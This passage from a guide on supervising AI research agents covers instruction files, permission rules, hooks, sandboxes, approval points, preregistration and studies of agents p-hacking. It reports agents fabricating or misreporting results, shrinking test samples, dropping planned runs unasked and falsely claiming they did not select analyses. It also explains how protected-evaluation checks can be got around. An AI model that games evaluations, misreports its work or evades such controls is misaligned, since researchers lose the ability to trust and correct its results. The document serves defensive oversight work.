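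Zimmer and colleagues expect the researcher to read the report as it grows and redirect the work, but this solves the problem only if she does so. A safer version of rule IV would list the decisions that always require her input, such as dropping a planned run, replacing a dataset or changing a setting in only one group, and let the agent continue with everything else.

### Do written rules change what agents do?

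The MLR-Bench results show that an explicit ban doesn't reliably prevent fabrication. Whether the ban had any effect is unknown, because no group of agents did the same tasks without it. By contrast, Zimmer and colleagues report that after they added rule I, the agent either completed the work it had announced or explained in advance what it would postpone. They also report that enforcing numerical checks brought significant improvements. They had no comparison group either, and better models or clearer requests could have contributed.

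*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) did include a comparison group, but it studied software development. Khatri gave Claude Code and Codex real programming tasks from three open-source Python projects, 15 for both agents and two more for Codex alone. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times under each of three conditions: with no instruction file, with the project's full AGENTS.md, and with a set of wiki pages it could consult when needed. A run passed if the finished code satisfied tests the agent had never seen.

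| Condition | Claude Code, runs passed | Codex, runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction file | 24 of 45 (53.3%) | 30 of 51 (58.8%) |
| Full instruction file | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) |
| Wiki pages on demand | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 27 of 51 (52.9%) |

The instruction file raised one agent's total by one run and lowered the other's by one. Khatri examined runs that had almost passed and found that the agents lacked programming skill, not information that the file could have provided. In one case, the agent knew the relevant rule from the code but implemented the check incorrectly.

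The study can't rule out a useful effect, even on correctness. An agent usually either passed every attempt at a task or failed every attempt, whatever it had read, so only a few tasks could show a difference. Khatri calculates that his design would have detected a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time. To detect a difference of 10 points reliably, he would need roughly 120 to 200 tasks.

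It is even less informative about honesty. The hidden tests measured only whether the code worked, so an agent that failed and admitted it scored the same as one that failed and claimed success. The instruction files contained ordinary project guidance such as coding conventions, not rules against fabrication. A file can't give an agent programming skill it lacks, but the agent can still report truthfully that it failed.

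One exploratory finding suggests that written advice can change behaviour without changing correctness. One project's instruction file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it. The comparison covered only four tasks, and the difference is not statistically significant. A direct study of honesty would give agents the same difficult tasks with and without an integrity rule, then compare their reports with the logs. If the rule cut the share of false reports from 50% to 25%, about 58 independent tasks in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

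### Why instruction files keep growing

When people add a rule after every failure, the instruction file gets longer. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) traced 247,694 instructions through the version histories of 1,867 software projects. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its recorded life, and the median file ended with 39. Rewrites that deleted at least three quarters of a file accounted for 67.2% of removals, and developers rarely removed instructions one by one. In 52 files followed through their first rewrite, growth then resumed faster than before.

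Chakrabarti argues that people forget why they added an instruction and are then afraid to delete it. The data show that developers are less likely to delete older instructions, the opposite of what we would expect if instructions simply became outdated. Testing is little help because two instructions may prevent the same failure, so deleting either one seems harmless but deleting both brings the failure back. To be certain, a developer would have to test every combination of instructions, and 39 instructions have 2³⁹ combinations, or about 550 billion.

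His remedy is to write the reason for each instruction in a comment beside it. In a simulation, an AI model repeatedly revised a list of instructions to satisfy requirements it couldn't see. After 51 rounds, lists with comments were 1.4% longer than a reference list, while those without were 211.3% longer. Both kinds of list satisfied 44% of the hidden requirements, so the comments kept the lists short without making the agent more compliant. In a small test on instruction files from real projects, however, pruning with the help of comments improved compliance by 17.7%.

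Claude Code removes HTML comments on their own lines before it passes CLAUDE.md to the model, so a researcher can use them to record her reasons for a rule without giving the agent more to read. This is especially useful for integrity rules. If a ban on changing the sample count works, the problem stops, and a colleague who later tidies up the file may delete the ban as unnecessary. A comment such as "added after the agent tested on 200 photographs instead of 2,000" would let him see why the ban is there.

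### Permissions, hooks and sandboxes

An enforced rule doesn't depend on the model's memory or cooperation. The main controls act at different moments, and each leaves something uncovered.

| Control | What applies it | What it can restrict | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | The model | Any behaviour that words can describe | Anything the model overlooks or disregards |
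| Permission rule | The harness, before the agent uses a tool | Particular tools, commands and files | An allowed command that does more than its name suggests |
| Hook | The harness, at a set event | Anything a script can test | Actions that don't trigger the hook |
| Sandbox | The operating system, while a command runs | Access to files and networks | Changes inside folders the agent may write to |

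By default, Claude Code lets the agent read files freely but asks the user before the agent edits a file or runs most commands. If the user chooses "don't ask again", Anthropic explains, the permission lasts until the end of the session for edits, but permanently for a given command in that project. A deny rule is stronger because it blocks the action without asking. Researchers who copy someone else's settings should check what they allow. *My Claude Code Setup*, a guide with a template for academic projects, provides 37 written rules, but its permission settings allow every shell command and file edit, and its list of denied actions starts empty.

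A hook can block an action too, but only if the action triggers it. Anthropic provides a sample script that stops Claude Code's editing tools from changing protected files, but notes that the agent can still change them with a shell command. A sandbox can block those commands. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the operating system applies the sandbox's limits to each shell command and every program it starts, regardless of why the model ran the command. But Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, so the file-editing tools and hooks run outside it, as Anthropic notes. As the University of Vermont explains, permission rules cover the built-in editing tools, so a protected file needs both permission rules and a sandbox.

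The default settings also leave gaps. The agent can write anywhere in the project folder, which usually contains the evaluation script. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it outside, and a tired user may agree. A separate setting closes each gap.

### Turning "do not change the evaluation" into a check

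In the leaf project, "do not change the evaluation" is a reasonable request, but it doesn't define what counts as the evaluation. The researcher can make the request checkable in four steps.

1. She puts the evaluation script, the 2,000 test photographs and their labels in a folder called eval. The script always uses all 2,000 photographs. If the number were an option on the command line, the agent could choose 200 without changing the script. Her written rule now reads: "Every accuracy in the report must come from eval/evaluate.py. Do not edit anything in eval. If the evaluation fails, stop and report the failure."
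2. She makes the folder read-only with a deny rule for the editing tools and a sandbox restriction for shell commands. She also disables the option to retry commands outside the sandbox. An ordinary read-only mark on the file would not be enough, because an agent that runs under her account can remove it.
3. She computes a hash of every file in the folder. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different string. She saves the approved hashes outside the project, where the agent can't edit them, and installs a hook that compares them with the current files before every shell command.
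4. She tests the hook. She changes one character in the script, confirms that the hook blocks the next command, and restores the original. *My Claude Code Setup* recommends the same kind of test with a deliberate error. This also shows whether the hook is running at all. The template's own check on commits, for example, does nothing until the user runs an installation script.

On Linux, the hook in the third step can be very short:

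```bash
#!/bin/bash
cd "$CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR" || exit 2
if ! sha256sum --check --quiet /home/researcher/approved.sha256; then
  echo "Blocked: evaluation files differ from the approved version." >&2
  exit 2
fi
```

Exit code 2 makes Claude Code block the command, and the agent receives the message as an explanation. The read-only folder prevents a single command from editing the script, running it and restoring it before the next hash comparison, which would miss the change. If the folder's protection is set up incorrectly, the hash comparison will still catch any change that remains.

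The agent can still get around both. It could copy the script to another folder, reduce the sample count there and report the copy's results. It could also change code that the evaluation script loads, such as the code that prepares photographs for the classifier, so the researcher should include that code in the protected folder. Before she accepts the table, she should also run the approved script herself on the twenty saved classifiers, which takes far less time than training them.

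### What enforcement cannot cover

The protected evaluation ensures that the accuracies of 91.2% with weight decay and 91.0% without it are correct, but it doesn't stop the agent from calling weight decay "essential". The hashes would also still match if the agent compared the full recipe with a poorly tuned older classifier, or ran the unchanged evaluation on forty versions and reported the best one.

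A researcher can make part of this checkable by requiring the agent to state the size of each difference and how much the five runs vary. A script can then confirm that these numbers are present. Claude Code also supports hooks that use a model to check whether a condition holds. Such a hook might flag the word "essential", but its model may miss the same problem the agent missed. Whether 0.2 percentage points matter depends on what the classifier is for, so the person who needs it to identify leaves can judge that best.

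## Dividing the work into stages with approval points

Some questions, such as whether a difference matters, need the researcher's judgement, and she can give it only if the agent stops long enough for her to look at the work. An approval point is a place in the workflow where the agent waits until a person has reviewed the work and agreed to go on. The researcher needs enough approval points to catch mistakes in time, but not so many that she ends up watching every command.

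### From the question to an approved plan

In the workflow of Zimmer and colleagues, the first approval point comes before any experiment. The researcher supplies her materials, the question and the criteria for judging an answer. The agent asks clarifying questions, then drafts a plan for her to approve.

The clarifying questions bring out choices that the agent would otherwise make silently. Suppose that 1,800 of the 2,000 test photographs in the leaf project show common species and 200 show rare ones. A classifier that gets 95% of the common and 50% of the rare photographs right has an accuracy of 90.5% over all photographs, but only 72.5% if both groups count equally. If nobody asks which figure the researcher wants, the agent will pick one and report it simply as "accuracy".

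Mistakes are easiest to correct in the plan. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), an analysis of how agents fail at long tasks, notes that later steps depend on earlier ones being correct and in the right order, and that there are fewer ways to recover as the work proceeds. However, *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) cites an empirical study in which users were too quick to trust plans that looked plausible. Including numbers makes a plan harder to approve without thinking. "Exclude blurred photographs" sounds sensible, but "exclude 412 blurred photographs, 390 of them from one garden" makes the reader ask what happened in that garden.

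### One experiment in eight steps

After approval, the agent repeats the eight-step loop. If the researcher wanted to know whether larger images improve the leaf classifier, one pass could look like this:

1. **Explore.** The agent rereads the report, the to-do list and the version history, and finds no earlier test of image size.
2. **Plan.** It sets a goal and a hypothesis: fine leaf veins are invisible at the current size, so doubling it should help.
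3. **Implement.** It changes the image size and nothing else.
4. **Evaluate.** It goes through the three tiers of rule VII: a few seconds to catch crashes, a few minutes on a small subset, then the full evaluation for the report.
5. **Analyse.** It compares the result with the baseline and looks for an explanation.
6. **Record.** It fills in the report fields that rule IX requires, from the goal and hypothesis to the next steps.
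7. **Commit.** It saves this version with a message in a fixed format, such as `exp(E014): double image size -- accuracy=91.9`.
8. **Iterate.** It chooses the next experiment.

Because every message has the same format, the researcher can list all experiments and their results, including the failures, with one command. But the agent writes the result in each message, so she still has to trace it to a log before relying on it.

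Because the agent records and commits an experiment after it knows the result, it could adjust the hypothesis to fit, and the version history would not show the change. An extra commit before the full evaluation, with the goal, hypothesis and method already filled in, would make any such change visible and take almost no effort.

The tiers can also mislead if the agent uses the small tests to judge ideas. In a project on pruning, which shrinks a language model by setting some of its parameters to zero, Zimmer and colleagues report that several extensions had no benefit on small models but improved results on larger ones by 7–11%. An agent that dropped every idea that showed no early benefit would have missed these improvements. Under their rule, the agent may therefore use small runs to catch bugs but not to draw any conclusions.

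The loop contains no approval point. Once the researcher approves the plan, the agent continues until something unexpected happens or the plan needs to change, though she can interrupt at any time.

### Which decisions need a person

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent system design, describes three common arrangements: a person approves an action beforehand, reviews it afterwards, or steps in only when a warning sign halts the agent. Builders of general-purpose agents mostly reserve approval for dangerous actions. In the public collection of agent workflows behind *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, 36% included human approval, mainly for destructive actions, financial actions, and actions affecting live or outside systems. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* recommends placing the checkpoint at the step that can't be undone.

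The researcher needs to approve any step that can't be undone, even if it looks harmless. Once she has seen the results on held-out data, for example, she can't forget them, and they may influence every choice she makes afterwards. By contrast, she can restore a deleted file from a backup, and twenty badly configured runs waste only time and money. She also needs to approve decisions where a different choice would change what the result means.

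| Decision | What the agent can do unattended | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Check whether the data could answer it; suggest alternatives | Which question to ask |
| The outcome measure | Calculate the agreed measure | Which measure counts, and how large a difference would matter |
| Exclusions | List and count the doubtful cases, with reasons | Which cases to drop, before anyone knows how this affects the result |
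| Changes of scope | Fix crashes and save memory without changing the comparison | Whether to drop runs, replace a dataset or change a setting in one group |
| Held-out data | Prepare the evaluation and test it on other data | When to open the data |
| The final claim | Fill in tables and draft the text | What the evidence supports |

Existing systems divide the work in similar ways. *HLER* (2026), a system for empirical economics, generates questions and screens them against the available data, and then a person selects one. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) offers seven settings, from full autonomy to approval at every stage, and argues for requiring approval only at a few important decisions, such as the hypothesis and the experimental design. It also learns to pause more often at stages where the researcher often overrules it, and to run stages she nearly always approves without asking. This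 saves time, but a high approval rate can also mean that she has stopped reading what she approves. Opening held-out data should therefore always require approval, however often she has agreed to it before.

The pruning project shows why changes of scope belong on the list. Zimmer and colleagues asked the agent to repair a method for choosing which parameters to remove. The agent concluded that the method was mathematically flawed and instead developed a correction for the remaining parameters, which the researchers welcomed as a discovery. In the same project, the agent found removing 60% of the parameters more promising than removing 50%, and did not complete the remaining experiments at 50%, so one line in its plot ends early. Both changes may have been good decisions, but the agent made the second one for its own reasons, and a reader could easily overlook it.

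There is little direct evidence that approval points improve research. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) compares HLER with a version that has no human decisions. That version also lets a language model write the code for preparing data and estimating effects, while HLER uses fixed programs, so any difference could come from the code. *PaperClaw* (2026) compares one autonomous paper with one that a person steered, on a different topic. Both received an overall score of 7.0, but two papers can't show whether steering made the reported results more reliable. A separate autonomous draft that stalled before it measured anything scored 3.0, which suggests that steering helps most when the agent gets stuck.

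### How far apart the reviews should be

If each step of a project has an independent 2% chance of an unnoticed error, the chance that 40 steps contain at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. The 2% is an illustration, not a measurement of any agent.

Reviews limit how much work builds on an error, but they don't lower this figure, because they come after the errors. If every step depends on the one before, the *j*th step after a review is affected by an error with probability 1 − 0.98ʲ. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of affected steps. The table assumes that each review finds every error and that the agent repairs it before continuing.

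| Review after every | Chance of an error between two reviews | Expected affected steps, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 55% | 12.8 |
| 10 steps | 18% | 4.1 |
| 5 steps | 10% | 2.3 |

Going from one review to four saves almost nine steps of spoiled work, while going from four to eight saves fewer than two. These figures generously assume that reviews catch every error. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) treats human oversight as another check whose reliability has to be established. If a review catches only half of the errors, the chance that at least one remains after all 40 steps is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%, whether the researcher reviews once or eight times. More frequent reviews reduce that chance only if she reads short stretches more carefully than long ones.

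Errors in real projects are rarely independent. Several may have a common cause, such as a misread data column. If nine projects in ten contain no errors and every step in the tenth has a 20% chance of one, the average is still 2% per step, but the chance that a 40-step project contains any error falls from 55% to 10%. The tenth project, however, contains eight errors on average. A review after the first few steps has a good chance of exposing the common cause, while running 35 more steps before the review mostly adds more faulty work.

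An early error can also produce later ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, cites evidence that failures cluster at particular stages. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes that agents made in software engineering and general computer use. The share of mistakes that were new, rather than the result of earlier ones, fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. The agents rarely caught and corrected their first mistake.

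Models also tend to repeat mistakes that are already in their context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that 20%, 48% and 33% of annotated failures from three agent benchmarks resembled this pattern. These percentages are rough and come from older models and tasks such as online shopping, so they won't carry over to research.

If 2% is the chance of a new error, this kind of dependence does not change the 55% but adds further errors after the first. The researcher should therefore review more often at the beginning, and always before many steps come to depend on one file, such as the evaluation script. When she finds an error, returning to the last sound commit and starting a new session is probably safer than correcting the agent in a conversation that still contains the mistake.

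### Freezing a design before the results exist

Approving a plan achieves little if someone can change it later without leaving a trace. Preregistration means fixing the hypothesis and the analysis in a dated record before anyone sees the results. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, describe how they did this in a project that relied heavily on coding agents. They had trained a small program to play a shooting game by imitating a scripted player, and wanted to know how much of its lost accuracy came from late decisions and how much from bad ones. Claude Code and Codex proposed designs, wrote the scripts, launched the runs and drafted the analyses. The researchers used four safeguards:

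1. They wrote down each design with numerical criteria for the verdict, and computed its SHA-256 hash before they opened the random seeds. The seeds determine which games the program plays, so unopened seeds serve as unseen test data. They also froze the hashes of the scripts and the trained program.
2. They ran every analysis script on artificial data first. A positive control contains an effect that the script should find, and a negative control contains none.
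3. A script generated every reported number from the log files, and an automatic check compared the numbers in the paper with those files.
4. The researchers reviewed each design and each result themselves.

The numerical criteria limited what they could claim. In one experiment, further training raised the program's accuracy by 4.1 percentage points, which an agent could easily have written up as a success. But the program still made worse decisions than the scripted player and lost 4.5 points as a result. The frozen design allowed a loss of at most 2 points for a "strong success", so the verdict was "partial success".

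Before replaying recorded games in another experiment, they decided not to trust the replay unless it reproduced at least 90% of the games exactly. It reproduced none of 150, so they discarded the results as evidence. The replay program handled time incorrectly, and its self-test could not catch the error because it compared the program with another that made the same mistake.

Shin and colleagues describe this procedure but did not run the same project without the safeguards, so nobody knows how many errors the safeguards prevented. They credit their checks with catching two errors, but simple counts of words, pages and citations exposed one of them, an agent's draft that had cut the manuscript from 7,545 to about 1,100 words. Freezing a study's design also did not guarantee that the team would follow it. In one design they committed to reporting the results whatever they were, but they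 withdrew the study after 1,500 games because of an outside service's terms, which they disclose as a deviation.

A hash alone does not prove that a plan was written before the results. *ContextEcho* (2026) notes that its hashes show only that the documents are unchanged; the evidence that the plans came first is the dates written in them. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) acknowledges that only a private repository records when its design was frozen. A dishonest researcher could compute the hash after seeing the results, or freeze ten designs and show only the one that worked.

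Outside records help show when a plan was fixed. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) obtained independent timestamps for its analysis plan before generating the random assignment. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) registered its studies publicly and created a one-time marker and a log entry before each access to real outcome data. It also helps to freeze more than the plan. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) put its predictions, numerical pass marks and held-out data in a single commit for each model.

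An approval should be hard to fake or rush. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), data collection could not start until at least 24 hours after the lead investigator had signed the design through an outside channel. Automatic checks also confirmed that the design contained no unfinished passages and that the hashes matched the current files. A trial of the task's difficulty could still block the run, and nobody read the responses during collection.

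### A small project from plan to final table

The leaf researcher now wants to know whether cropping each photograph to the leaf improves her classifier. She has already seen results on her 2,000 test photographs, so she sets aside 1,000 new ones in a folder that the agent can't read. The project has four approval points.

The agent gives her a one-page plan to train the classifier five times with cropping and five times without, using the same five seeds for both. The draft gives the outcome as "accuracy or another suitable metric" and proposes to "remove low-quality photographs". She asks the agent to fix both points, because it could choose the metric after seeing the results and could call almost any photograph low-quality. The corrected plan measures the share of all 1,000 photographs that the classifier identifies correctly, averaged over five runs, and excludes no photographs. A difference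 of at least 1 percentage point in either direction counts as an effect, and anything smaller counts as "no useful difference". She commits the plan and emails its hash to a colleague so that she has a dated record outside the project.

**The data and the trial run.** The agent writes the cropping program and runs one short training job. It also tests the analysis script on two invented tables. The script correctly reports an effect for the table with a difference of 3 points, and none for the table with no difference. The researcher then sees these counts:

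| Training photographs | Number |
|---|---|
| Total | 12,000 |
| Cropped successfully | 11,640 |
| No leaf found | 360 |
| Pines and spruces among those without a leaf | 310 |

The agent suggests leaving the 360 photographs out of the cropped version. She stops the work here because the program evidently doesn't recognise needles. The cropped classifier would learn from fewer conifers than the uncropped one, so the comparison would no longer test cropping alone. She decides that both versions will keep all 12,000 photographs and that the program will leave a photograph whole if it finds no leaf. She adds this rule to the plan as a dated amendment and sends her colleague the new hash. She also looks at thirty cropped photographs, since the counts wouldn't show whether the program had cut leaves in half.

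The ten training runs can now proceed overnight. The agent may restart a crashed run with identical settings, but it must stop if a run needs different ones.

In the morning, before the agent uses the held-out test data, she checks a list of the runs with their seeds, settings and accuracy on the validation photographs. Nine have finished. The tenth ran out of memory, and the agent asks whether it may halve the batch size. She has it repeat the run with the original settings on a processor with more memory. If she had already seen the test results, nobody could tell whether they had influenced this decision. She would stop the work here if any setting other than cropping differed between the two groups, or if the validation accuracy were suspiciously high, which could mean that the training and validation sets contained copies of the same photographs.

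After all ten runs finish, she checks that the evaluation script still matches its approved hash and runs it herself on the new photographs. The script uses up a one-time marker, so running it again would require a new marker and leave a record.

**The table and the claim.** She sees the results for each seed and the agent's draft of the conclusion.

| Seed | Without cropping | With cropping | Difference in points |
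|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6% | 89.7% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 89.1% | 90.7% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 88.9% | 90.2% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 88.7% | 90.5% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 89.2% | 90.4% | 1.2 |
| Mean | 88.9% | 90.3% | 1.4 |

A script regenerates every cell of the table from the logs, and she would reject the table if any cell did not match. The mean difference of 1.4 points meets the criterion in the plan. But the agent's draft concludes that cropping "makes the classifier robust to changes in background", which the project never tested because all the photographs come from the same gardens. She changes the sentence to say that cropping raised accuracy from 88.9% to 90.3% on new photographs from these gardens.

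If the difference had been 0.8 points, the result would have been "no useful difference", even if the agent had then found that cropping helped a lot with oaks. She could have reported the oak finding as an idea for later, but she would have needed photographs that nobody had opened yet to test it.

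## Statistical analysis by agents and the search for significant results

A correctly calculated p-value overstates the evidence if the agent picked the analysis because of its result, as with the oaks in the cropping project. Human analysts make the same mistake, but an agent can try hundreds of analyses in the time a person needs for a few.

### How selection spoils a correct p-value

In the cropping project, accuracy rose for all five seeds. If cropping made no difference, each pair of runs would be equally likely to favour either version, and all five would favour the same version in only 2 of the 32 possible patterns. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect, is therefore 2/32, or about 0.06. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is 0.05 or less. When there is no effect and the researcher fixed the analysis in advance,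 about 5% of studies give a significant result.

Choosing between two groups, as in the example of teenagers and adults, nearly doubles the risk of a false result. If the photographs show 20 kinds of tree and cropping helps with none of them, an agent that reports the smallest of 20 p-values will find a significant result 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰, assuming the tests are independent). The 5% false-positive rate applies only to an analyst who would have reported on the same kind of tree, such as oaks, whatever the data looked like, but this agent would have reported on whichever kind had the smallest p-value.

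The agent can run the same risk with a single test as with 20. It may look at a chart, notice that the oaks stand out and test only those. Someone who reads the log will find one test and no sign of a search, but the risk of a false result is much the same as if the agent had run all 20, because different data would have led it to a different test. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths. P-hacking is the usual name for searching among analyses until one is significant.

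Even a slight preference for low p-values is enough to produce too many false positives. Gunsilius and colleagues describe an agent that reports a certain analysis with probability 1 − p, where p is the p-value of that analysis, and otherwise switches to another one. The agent has no significance threshold and often reports non-significant results. Still, when there is no effect, 9.75% of the results it reports from that analysis are significant, almost twice the expected 5%.

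### Four agents and a programme that did nothing

To see how real agents behave, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect. Each of the 100 datasets covered 2,000 participants, half of whom were randomly given a place in the programme. Nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and self-rated health, were each measured after 6 and 12 months. The researchers prescribed the general method but let the agent choose the outcome, the participants to include and the control variables. They asked it for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study.

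| Agent | Datasets with a significant finding, although no effect existed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

An agent that tested 18 independent outcomes and reported the best one would find a significant result 60% of the time. It would need about 76 independent tests to reach 98%. The agents had far more than 18 analyses to choose from, since they could also vary subgroups and control variables. When GPT-6.1 Sol and the two Claude models corrected for multiple tests, they counted a median of 312 to 378 tests, depending on the model.

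The agents' statistical code worked correctly. Gunsilius and colleagues ran the programs that agents had written for a version of the trial with a real effect on thousands of new datasets with no effect. The programs found significant results in 4.1% to 5.9% of these datasets, about the false-positive rate expected of correct tests. A reviewer who checked the code line by line would have found nothing wrong.

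The rates were also high with data from real experiments. The same team took data from three published economics experiments and either shuffled who had received the treatment or added an imaginary treatment, so that no effect could exist. GPT-6 Luna reported significant findings in 97% of the 102 resulting datasets.

### Correcting a p-value by replaying the agent

A researcher can't wipe a colleague's memory and ask what he would have done with slightly different data, but she can do this with an agent. Gunsilius and colleagues use such replays to estimate a selection multiplier, λ:

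λ = (how often the agent picks the analysis when its p-value is at or below the reported one) ÷ (how often the agent picks it overall)

Suppose an agent reports p = 0.03 and λ is 2. In 10,000 datasets with no real effect, the analysis would give a p-value of 0.03 or less in 300, whether or not the agent picks it. If the agent picks it in 10% of all datasets but 20% of those 300 (twice the overall rate, since λ is 2), a reader would see the analysis in 1,000 datasets, 60 of which have a p-value of 0.03 or less. The corrected p-value is therefore 60/1,000, or 0.06, which is not significant at the 5% level.

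This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of picking the analysis given a small p-value into the probability of a small p-value given that the agent picked the analysis:

Pr(p ≤ 0.03 | picked) = Pr(p ≤ 0.03) × Pr(picked | p ≤ 0.03) ÷ Pr(picked) = 0.03 × 2 = 0.06

In general, the corrected p-value is the reported p-value multiplied by λ. If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, λ is 1. For the agent that reports an analysis with probability 1 − p, λ is 1.95 at the 5% threshold, which gives the 9.75% above.

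In practice, the researcher has one dataset and has to estimate λ from parts of it:

1. She draws many random subsamples, for example 200 of the 2,000 participants each. No participant appears twice in a subsample, because an agent might notice duplicates and change its behaviour.
2. She runs the agent's original code on every subsample and sorts them into those with a p-value at or below the reported one and those with a higher one. This is cheap. In some experiments the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it.
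3. She starts a fresh agent with the original prompt on a number of subsamples from each group, and records how often it arrives at the same statistical model and the same null hypothesis.
4. She combines the two rates. If the agent picks the analysis at rate a₁ in the favourable group and a₀ in the other, the corrected p-value is p·a₁ ÷ (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀).

The weights p and 1 − p are needed because only a fraction p of all datasets would be favourable without an effect, but she replays a much larger share of favourable subsamples.

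In the simulations, the correction lowered GPT-6 Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1% for the employment trials, with 640 replays per finding, and from 97% to 5.9% for the published data, with 240. It typically multiplied p-values in the employment trials by about 19, so a reported p-value of 0.01 would become 0.19.

### Minimum wages and immigration

Gunsilius and colleagues also tried the method on real questions, where the multipliers were much smaller. They gave GPT-6 Luna the data from a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, who compared 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They asked the agent for the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses it could justify. The agent reported that the increase raised employment by 2.97 workers per restaurant (p = 0.025).

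In the replays, the agent picked this analysis in 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others. The multiplier is 1.72 and the corrected p-value is 0.043. This is below 0.05, but an upper bound that allows for the limited number of replays is 0.052, so the result is not significant by this stricter standard.

The replays also show how the agents chose among several measures of employment, for instance with or without managers. They chose a given measure at least twice as often when it produced the most significant result. However, two AI reviewers judged 99.5% of the analyses to be methodologically sound. A reviewer who checks only whether the reported method is reasonable will miss this kind of selection, because the agent is choosing among reasonable methods.

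Other models behaved differently on the same task. GPT-6.1 Sol had a multiplier of 1.98, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 had one of almost exactly 1. Sonnet did not lead with the most significant result, giving as its reason that it had looked at about 30. Its logs mentioned Card and Krueger's study 18.7% of the time, so its multiplier might reflect memorization of the published analysis, but the multiplier was still about 1 after the researchers disguised the data. However, the same model reported significant findings in 74% of the employment trials. A researcher therefore can't assume that an agent that shows restraint on one project will show it on the next.

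The immigration question was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. GPT-6 Luna received survey data on 154,921 people in 46 countries. The request came from a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted to lead a policy brief with the most compelling finding. The agent ran the same regression for six welfare questions and chose the one about support for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate". In that regression, more immigration was associated with less support (p = 0.0123).

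The agent wrote in its log that it tested the other outcomes as a check of breadth and that these tests would not influence its choice of model. The replays contradict this, which shows that an agent's statement that it didn't select is weak evidence. The multiplier was 2.42, and the corrected p-value was 0.0299. This finding remains significant even at the upper bound, so the correction doesn't automatically make a result non-significant.

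### What the correction assumes and what it costs

The method corrects only for selection. It assumes that the test would be valid if chosen in advance, and that the data consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries. It doesn't cover time series or maps, where neighbouring values depend on each other.

The agent must also select at least as strongly on the subsamples as on the full data. This can fail if the data contain a second, modest effect that is detectable among 2,000 participants but not among 200. The agent then has an additional finding to choose from on the full data that it lacks in the replays, so the multiplier may come out too low. More replays would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

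The method also requires the agent to return to the same analysis often enough, which it may not do after an open-ended request. In the employment trials, GPT-6 Luna picked its original analysis again in 10% of the favourable subsamples and 0.3% of the others. For 19 of 99 findings, no replay picked the original analysis, so there was no estimate. The method treats such findings as not significant.

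Gunsilius and colleagues call their most demanding assumption "trust your agent". The code has to do what the agent claims, and the agent has to describe its analysis accurately and judge correctly whether two analyses match. In the long projects described in *Into the Unknown*, the papers often did not match the code. A single regression is much easier to describe, but the researcher should still compare the description with the code before paying for replays. In the minimum-wage study, a stronger model checked whether the analyses matched.

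The replays also don't account for the researcher's own choices. Kosch (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, warns that researchers may adjust their prompts, deliberately or not, until a language model gives the answer they hoped for. The correction assumes that the researcher wrote her prompt without regard to the data, never revised it, and didn't pick the best of several sessions. Even if each session has a false-positive rate of only 5%, someone who runs ten independent sessions and reports the most striking result will have a false finding about 40% of the time. Even a complete log of one session doesn't show the other nine, so she needs to record every session she starts.

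Correcting one p-value took 240 to 640 agent runs in the simulations, 1,000 in the immigration study and 3,000 in the minimum-wage study. The method also misses real effects more often than a test chosen in advance. When the employment programme truly raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected the effect in 79% of datasets, while the replay test confirmed the agent's finding in 49%. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%.

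### Why the agents' own corrections fall short

Agents often try to correct for this problem themselves. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies a p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict overall but adjusts the smallest p-value in the same way. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1 Sol counted 26 specifications and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70.

Such a correction is valid only if the list of tests was complete before anyone saw the data. The list must include tests the agent would have run if the data had looked different, like the test for birches, but agents count only the tests they ran. In 200 runs on minimum-wage data with shuffled treatments, the number of tests Sol counted ranged from 12 to 1,252, so the penalty for the same finding could differ a hundredfold. Across the replays, the agent settled on 129 different analyses, many of them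 not among the original 26. If Sol had corrected for all 129, only p-values of 0.0004 or lower would have remained significant. Gunsilius and colleagues correct only for the selection that took place, and estimate a corrected p-value of 0.053 for Sol's finding.

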